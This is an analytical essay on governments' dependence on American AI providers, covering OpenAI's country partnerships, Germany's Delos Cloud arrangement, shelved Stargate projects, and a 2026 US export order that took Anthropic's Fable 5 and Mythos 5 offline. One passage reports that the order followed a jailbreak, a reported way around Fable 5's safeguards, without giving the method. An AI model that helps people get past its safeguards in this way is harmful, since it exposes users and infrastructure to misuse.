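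The oil concession analogy overstates OpenAI's power because a concession gave a company exclusive rights to a territory, while a government unhappy with OpenAI can switch to a competitor, at least if it has kept its systems flexible. But the analogy also understates OpenAI's power. Oil states could eventually nationalise the industry because the oil was in their own ground, whereas a government that seized a Stargate data centre would get the building and the chips but have no claim on the next model.

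### Adapted access and managed dependence

OpenAI can answer much of this by pointing out that it never promised countries their own models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it has said that it does not aim to help countries own models. It instead offers them access to well-adapted models, which is what Kwon meant by supplying the engine and leaving the steering to them.

OpenAI's EU Economic Blueprint 2.0, published in January 2026, applies this view to Europe as a whole. It presents data on how Europeans use AI and proposes measures to close the gap in adoption. These include AI training for 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses, a €500,000 grant for research on young people's safety, and a regional version of the programme called OpenAI for Europe. OpenAI can help Europe use more AI, but if the problem is that Europe owns too little AI, more use of ChatGPT could make that problem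 worse.

A company that openly sells access is not guilty of sovereignty washing, but OpenAI does not always describe what it sells as access. It announced its German partnership as "sovereign" and described the hosting arrangements as a way to "ensure sovereignty".

The survey by Meinhardt and colleagues is the closest thing to an audit of these offers, though it relies on public information. It counts only OpenAI projects that were explicitly part of OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI for Europe or Education for Countries, the programme's branch for schools and universities. About half of the 18 initiatives it found by June 2026 involved Stargate. Six were purely educational, and one, in Australia, was an investment in computing outside Stargate. So at least a third of the partners were getting software and training but no computing infrastructure. The count is a poor guide to how many projects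 were running, and OpenAI was already pulling back from some of the largest.

Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that most of the American companies' offers keep important data in the country, and that many give local developers their first access to advanced chips. But overall they find that the offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". OpenAI's Stargate adds to the dependence because it looks set to serve only the company's proprietary models. A country that wanted to change supplier could therefore be unable to use its best computers.

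The survey comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. One of its four authors, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. A sponsor would hardly have wanted the finding that customers remain dependent on these companies. The advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the sponsors better, so it deserves closer scrutiny.

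That advice rests on a definition of sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about AI. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay calls the task "calibrating interdependence". Countries should decide where dependence matters most to them, fund domestic companies and choose open-source alternatives where they can. The German government took a similar view in a written answer to parliament, published by the Bundestag as *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (2024). It said that proprietary cloud software does not necessarily threaten digital sovereignty, and that the government needs to act only when unwanted dependencies result.

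This definition is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but almost any contract could meet it, since a government that signs away its options has also made an independent decision. It is only useful if agency also means that the country can still say no when the contract comes up for renewal.

Germany's history with Microsoft shows how a government can lose that ability without deciding to. According to the members of parliament who put the questions, federal spending on Microsoft's services and licences rose from €74 million in 2017 to €198 million in 2023. By 2024 Microsoft would not promise to keep developing the office software that German ministries ran on their own machines, because it wanted customers to move to its cloud. The government therefore began examining Delos, a German version of that cloud. OpenAI chose Delos for its German service.

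### OpenAI for Germany, layer by layer

OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Germany with Microsoft and the German software company SAP on 24 September 2025, and planned to launch it in 2026. The service is meant for millions of public employees, who would use it for work such as managing records and analysing administrative data. It is to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure software. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips.

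Delos is an attempt to use Microsoft's software without giving Microsoft control. Microsoft supplies the software and its updates, but only Delos operates the system, in its own data centres. Microsoft therefore has no legal right to the data, according to heise online's *Despite dependency and data protection risks*. european.cloud's directory entry *Delos Cloud* adds that the system is physically separate from Microsoft's and that Germany's cybersecurity agency monitors the traffic leaving it.

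The table shows who has power over each layer. The entries for chips, the model and applications are partly inferred, because the announcement does not give the contract terms.

| Layer | Owner | Who could cut it off | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Delos, owned by SAP | Delos or the German authorities | German and EU |
| Chips | Presumably Delos or SAP | The US government could block new chips, but not easily stop installed ones | German and EU for use, US export controls for supply |
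| Cloud software | Microsoft | Delos runs it, but Microsoft could withhold updates | German and EU for Delos, US for Microsoft |
| Model | OpenAI | OpenAI could withhold new versions, and perhaps stop the current one | US for OpenAI, German and EU for use |
| Applications | SAP or its public customers | Whoever runs the application | German and EU |

Meinhardt and colleagues say that a cloud run by a local company can shield against American demands for data. Delos should therefore give German authorities much better protection from the CLOUD Act than an ordinary Microsoft contract would. Critics of the early sovereign clouds had asked for this protection above all.

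Delos offers less protection against a cut-off. The German government told parliament in 2024 that a cloud of this size needs a technical connection to Microsoft for updates, and its checks on security and sovereignty were still under way. Delos promises that the cloud can run for at least a few months without updates. Heise online reported that this was meant to buy Germany time if Trump threatened it with technology sanctions. A few months would be long enough to negotiate or move the most urgent work, but probably too short to replace a system that millions of people rely on. Software also becomes less secure the longer it goes without updates.

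The model might last longer, because a trained model does not stop working when its developer stops improving it. If Delos holds a complete copy, as its physical separation from Microsoft would seem to require, the service could survive a long dispute with the US government and would become outdated only gradually. If the copy needs regular authorisation from OpenAI, it could stop working within days. The companies did not say in their announcement which arrangement they chose, although the claim to sovereignty depends heavily on it.

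On this evidence, OpenAI for Germany offers substantial control over data and some time to respond to a cut-off, so it would be unfair to dismiss it as sovereignty washing. But German ministries have no evident say over how OpenAI trains the model or what the model refuses to do, so the word "sovereign" fits the hosting much better than the AI.

The protection also costs more. Delos's then chief executive said in 2023 that Microsoft's ordinary cloud would be cheaper, and by 2024 at least six of Germany's 16 states were planning to use Microsoft's standard services, even though Chancellor Olaf Scholz had personally urged the states to consider Delos. RPTU's *Microsoft cloud data trap?* reports that the German Informatics Society objected to the whole direction and warned of "unacceptable risks to Germany's digital independence". Delos was still looking for customers in 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's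 *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026) reports that the consultancy Sopra Steria became a partner that June to help public bodies move to Delos's cloud.

### Open-weight models as a way out

The model may be the layer Germany controls least, but it is also the easiest to replace. If OpenAI withdrew its model, Delos would still have the 4,000 chips in its data centres and could run an open-weight model on them. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend such models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, has called open-source AI a "cornerstone of digital sovereignty". Hugging Face has a commercial interest in saying so, but a supplier can't cut off a model that has already been downloaded. Delos could even choose one of OpenAI's own open-weight models, so a government can leave OpenAI's service and still use some of its technology.

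This independence is limited, because an open-weight model needs the same foreign chips as any other, and often a foreign cloud. The tools around the model can also leave a government that moves away from OpenAI more dependent on Nvidia. Yew and colleagues point out that Nvidia's NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year.

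Governments also give up some capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best proprietary ones. They are probably good enough for summarising files and drafting letters, but the gap may be serious for a government that has to defend its networks against attackers with newer models. A ministry can run a Chinese model on isolated machines without sending any data to China, but it still has to trust how the developer trained it.

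A German research consortium has built Soofi S, a model that companies can run on their own hardware to reduce their dependence on American providers, according to *AI made in Germany* (2026). EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) reports that SAP's Joule Studio offers more than 70 models. It also reports that the company's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said in October 2026 that export controls and the European debate about sovereignty were influencing what customers asked for. However, having many models to choose from helps a ministry leave OpenAI only if it has already tried one of them on its real work.

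## 2026: withdrawn projects, a US export order and new government deals

### Stargate UK and Stargate Norway

In April 2026 OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, which it had announced the previous September with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. The partners planned to start with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps grow to 31,000, so that OpenAI's models could run inside Britain for work where jurisdiction matters, such as public services and regulated industries. OpenAI said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment.

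That explanation is plausible for Britain, where electricity is expensive. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also lists energy costs, regulation and a shortage of capital among the constraints on data centres across Europe. But OpenAI also drew back in Norway, where it had planned a site near Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Cheap hydropower was one of the area's attractions, so power prices can hardly explain that retreat. OpenAI was probably also reconsidering how much computing it wanted to pay for.

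Britain lost a promised way to run OpenAI's models on sensitive work at home, and Norway lost the promise that its start-ups and researchers would get priority, but neither lost a service that people already relied on. Both still have land and power that another tenant can use, though that tenant wouldn't have to keep OpenAI's promises.

In 2025, critics worried mainly that Washington would cut countries off or that OpenAI would become too powerful inside them. They said much less about the risk that OpenAI would leave. Partner countries depend on OpenAI's budget as well as on American law, and in April the budget was the first of the two to matter. The retreat is also some evidence against seeing OpenAI as a quasi-state, since a government has to keep serving its regions even when doing so is expensive.

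### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no practical way to offer the models only to Americans, so it disabled both for everyone and left its other models running.

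The order did not concern OpenAI or any OpenAI for Countries project, but OpenAI is subject to the same export controls. It was also the first known case of the US government withdrawing a leading American model from the rest of the world.

The government's stated reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at cybersecurity work, and Anthropic had released it only to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use, was only days old. Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, sets out the competing accounts in *The Anthropic episode*. Amazon had reportedly flagged a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and senior officials thought it dangerous enough to want the model taken down. Anthropic replied that the method worked only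 in one context, that it could fix the flaw, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give comparable output. Some of the officials involved reportedly came to regard the document that had alarmed them as misleading.

If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 has similar abilities to the Anthropic models Washington restricted, OpenAI's government customers have little reason to be reassured that they kept their access. They could not predict a cut-off from a model's abilities alone. The supplier's relations with the administration might matter just as much, and Anthropic's were bad.

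Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, even though Britain is a close ally and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The EU raised the matter in talks with Washington. The cut-off was temporary, and by November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

Some politicians overstated the immediate damage. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been stripped of Fable 5, but the model had launched only days earlier, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it. The loss of access was probably more serious for the defenders of critical infrastructure who were using Mythos 5 to find and patch weaknesses.

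### Was it a "kill switch"?

Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, called the order a kill switch, as did the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Council thought the threat had become real. It saw the order as part of America's race with China and believed it was meant partly to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling the models (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers).

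The Council also gave two earlier examples. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would suspend its services throughout Venezuela because of an American executive order. But Adobe obtained a US licence later that month and kept serving its customers there.

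Christakis replied that the order was probably a security measure, perhaps a mistaken one, rather than a weapon against Europe. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. They turned to export controls when they needed a legal order, because no other law would have stopped the models as quickly.

Export controls can stop a foreigner from receiving controlled technology, but they give the government no obvious power over an American using an American model at home. The president's emergency economic powers reach further, but they require a declared national emergency and a threat at least substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct production, and the government cannot recall AI software the way it can recall a drug. On this reading, the order singled out foreigners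 because that was what the available law allowed, and the government seems to have been content for Americans to lose the models as well.

This account of the motive is convincing, and it fits the facts better than the Council's, which described the suspension as one for non-US users although Americans lost the models too. But it offers foreign users little reassurance. If export control is the only tool Washington can use at short notice, foreigners are the people it can legally cut off whenever a model alarms it. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A company that checked its customers' nationality could comply with a similar order and keep serving Americans.

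Schaake predicted in 2025 that the power to switch off a country's AI would give Washington leverage. The order confirmed that this power exists and can take effect within hours, as officials reportedly gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. But the US does not appear to have demanded any concession from Europe in return for the models, so the order did not show Washington using the power as leverage. Christakis, who criticised the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by threat, agrees that Europe's dependence on US models is real.

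The French AI and Digital Council argued that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with the US but would not stop Washington from cutting off an American service. This must be right for any service that the American company operates, because the order concerned who was using the models and applied wherever they were. Anthropic could have cut off access through a server in Paris in the same way as through one in Virginia.

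A separately run cloud such as Germany's Delos is harder to judge, because it might hold its own copy of the model. But American export rules also cover re-exports and some transfers within a foreign country, so an operator that kept running it could face penalties or lose its next shipment of chips. A downloaded open-weight model would have been safer.

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, held a workshop on these questions five days after the order. Their summary, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests that countries want "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices in their own interests. Most will look for assured access to foreign models while building something of their own in case that access fails. Some will also look for things to bargain with, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a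 large market, though a country may be able to threaten to withhold these only once before its suppliers find alternatives.

The workshop found that the US could offer assured access in exchange for commitments on safety and security. But many countries no longer see the US as a credible long-term partner, and those with nothing to bargain with have no other protection. The memo also reports that the order mainly strengthened fears abroad of American control, even though its stated reason was a danger that other countries also face.

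After June many European politicians wanted alternatives to American AI, as Lisa Su of AMD had warned. Much of their attention went to the French company Mistral, but its models lagged behind the American ones. On 3 June the European Commission had published a package of proposals to support European chips, cloud services and AI. It put the investment at €422 billion over a decade, but Nolan reports that it had not settled how to pay for it. The package would require only about 10% of public cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and EuroStack's founder, Cristina Caffarra, called it "very feeble". If European customers need years to leave American suppliers, the risk of losing them does little to restrain Washington in the meantime.

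### Americans first

Later in June, OpenAI first released its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the US government. Digital Journal reported that this limited release was for the US only. Partner governments would therefore have had no access at first, regardless of their agreements with OpenAI.

A delayed launch is much less disruptive than a withdrawal, since nobody has yet built anything on the new model. There are also good reasons to test a powerful model with a few users before releasing it widely. But the preview weakens one part of Christakis's argument. He had pointed out that taking Fable 5 from Americans as well was a strange way to single out Europe. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Americans did get access that others did not. The preview is also the closest case so far to the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, although 20 companies and institutions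 waiting for a general release are very different from a small group planning to seize power.

The delay would hardly matter for most public services. The Stanford and Carnegie workshop distinguished tasks that a "good enough" model can handle from tasks that need the best model available. Checking an import permit is the first kind of task, but defending a power grid against hackers who have a newer model may not be.

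### Malta, Abu Dhabi and Chile

Governments continued to sign widely varying agreements with OpenAI during 2026. In May, Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). The agreement doesn't involve ministries' decisions, so a cut-off would annoy users but not stop the work of the state. It comes closest to what the analyst Jackson feared in 2025, because citizens ask OpenAI's product their questions directly. But OpenAI's promise to disclose censorship applies fully to its consumer products, so in that respect Maltese users are better protected than people who use OpenAI's models through a ministry.

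Abu Dhabi has gone much further, announcing four agreements on 2 November that involve regulation, oil, public wealth and education. One covers the permit checks described earlier, and another is the five-year agreement with Inception42. Under the other two, the state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models, and Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use them to find investments and assess risks. Abu Dhabi says it wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government, but the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that only one pilot, on food imports, was in operation.

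The permit system uses OpenAI's "local inference service", which runs the company's models inside the country. If OpenAI operates that service, as the name suggests, an American order like the one in June could stop it. For now, officials could go back to checking food imports by hand. That would be much harder after five years of agreements in every ministry, especially if the departments had stopped hiring people who know the rules.

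Abu Dhabi also has energy and money, both of which OpenAI needs. Altman named energy as one of the company's constraints when the ADNOC agreement was signed. Lee (2026) writes in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Participants in the workshop had this kind of leverage in mind, and it should make OpenAI reluctant to abandon the emirate as it did Stargate UK. But it also makes Miranda Bogen's concern more pressing, because OpenAI would find it harder to refuse an improper request from a government whose funds had invested in it.

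Chile's agreement, which the science minister Ximena Lincolao and Altman signed in November, is far more modest. *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (Grupo de Diarios América, 2026) carries a report by the newspaper El Mercurio, which obtained the three-page memorandum. The memorandum is not binding and commits nobody to investments, minimum purchases or infrastructure in Chile. OpenAI and the ministry will explore the use of ChatGPT and other tools in government, train civil servants and support start-ups. The text also mentions health, education, research and public services.

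The agreement gives OpenAI access to the Chilean government. Company representatives will join monthly working groups with the ministry, and the first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Civil servants trained on ChatGPT will presumably find it easier to buy more of it than to switch to a competitor.

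Gael Yeomans, a left-wing member of Chile's Chamber of Deputies, asked whether OpenAI would get access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. The memorandum leaves the terms on data and security to future contracts, so her question remains open. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who holds Chile's national prize for applied science, asked whether the country wanted to depend on a company with "so little ethics". The conservative deputy Eduardo Cretton dismissed the critics, saying some people would apparently prefer the state to remain a pedal-powered tank.

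*OpenAI en Chile* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, argues that the rush to modernise, rather than the use of OpenAI's tools itself, risks giving a company disproportionate influence over capabilities and priorities that Chile should settle through public decisions. Nothing in the memorandum obliges Chile to let this happen, and the country already has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries. Chileans could test the argument by checking whether ministries start paying for projects from the working groups that the plan never called for, which would prove the column right.

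Chile is also a leading producer of copper and lithium, which gives it some of the bargaining power that the workshop described. It has not used that power in the reported terms. This may be sensible while the agreement is non-binding and free, but Chile will be in a weaker position if it asks for guarantees only after its ministries depend on the tools.

### The American export programme

OpenAI announced that the US Commerce Department's American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program supports the Chilean partnership. OpenAI is an anchor partner of the programme. In November the department chose 33 groups of companies, each offering a complete package from hardware to applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments as a "menu". If a government chooses a package, the companies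 offering it get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

In 2025 OpenAI said it was coordinating with the US government, which is now helping to sell American AI as well. The Commerce Department also administers the export controls that Washington used against Anthropic, so it could recommend an American supplier to a foreign ministry and later have to cut that ministry off. A well-designed programme might reduce this risk by including firm assurances of access in its packages. The benefits that Stan lists go mainly to the sellers.

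It's unclear how much the programme added in Chile, since the memorandum there included no infrastructure and so needed no quick decision on chip exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June that the programme might only approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They wanted Washington to use it as a tool of economic statecraft. That might serve American interests better, but it would attach more of Washington's aims to each purchase a partner country makes, as Schaake had objected.

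### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's main reply in 2026 was that countries risk more by using too little AI than by depending on it. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, argued this in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, published in January. A capability overhang is the gap between what AI can already do and what most people use it for. Osborne reported that a typical "power user" uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of these capabilities per person as others. He argued that countries that fall behind may find it very hard to catch up.

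Waiting has real drawbacks, which critics of dependence often say little about. A country that refuses American models until it has an equally good one of its own may wait a very long time. But the figures measure the use of OpenAI's products, so a country that relied on Mistral or on open-weight models would seem to lag however well it used them. They also don't measure economic gains, and the French Council doubted that the most advanced models had yet brought significant ones. Osborne's examples suggest that people can take up AI without a national agreement. Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the top users of OpenAI's more autonomous tools, yet neither was in the first group of countries in its education programme.

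Osborne wrote five months before the order against Anthropic, and he assumed that access would continue. The more thoroughly a country follows his advice, the more it will lose if that access ends. His plans for 2026 also covered schools, health, skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups, and put much less emphasis on the data centres that came first in OpenAI's launch offer. Constantin mentions that Osborne has courted Canada for data centres, so OpenAI has not given up on them. But in Britain, Norway and Chile, the part of the offer that was supposed to support data sovereignty is now missing.

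OpenAI also pledged in its public-policy principles to resist the consolidation of power. Outsiders can't really check whether it keeps this pledge, because OpenAI has not said what market share, or how much reliance by a government, would be too much. Its principles for national security work are also difficult to check, because outsiders seldom see that work. A body with access to those deployments and the freedom to publish its findings could check whether OpenAI follows these principles. A fair test of the oversight initiative that OpenAI announced in 2026 is whether it creates such a body.

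Smaller promises are easier to verify. Anyone in Malta can ask ChatGPT about a subject that the government dislikes and check whether the answer discloses any omissions. Journalists have already confirmed that the Chilean memorandum contains no obligation to buy, and they can compare it with any later contracts the government publishes.

OpenAI does not seem to have promised any partner government continued access to its models. It could not keep an unconditional promise, because it has to obey an American export order. It could still commit to giving notice before it withdraws for commercial reasons, which Britain and Norway might have valued, and to leaving an older model running on the partner's own machines for as long as the law allows. A lawyer could check whether a contract includes both commitments.
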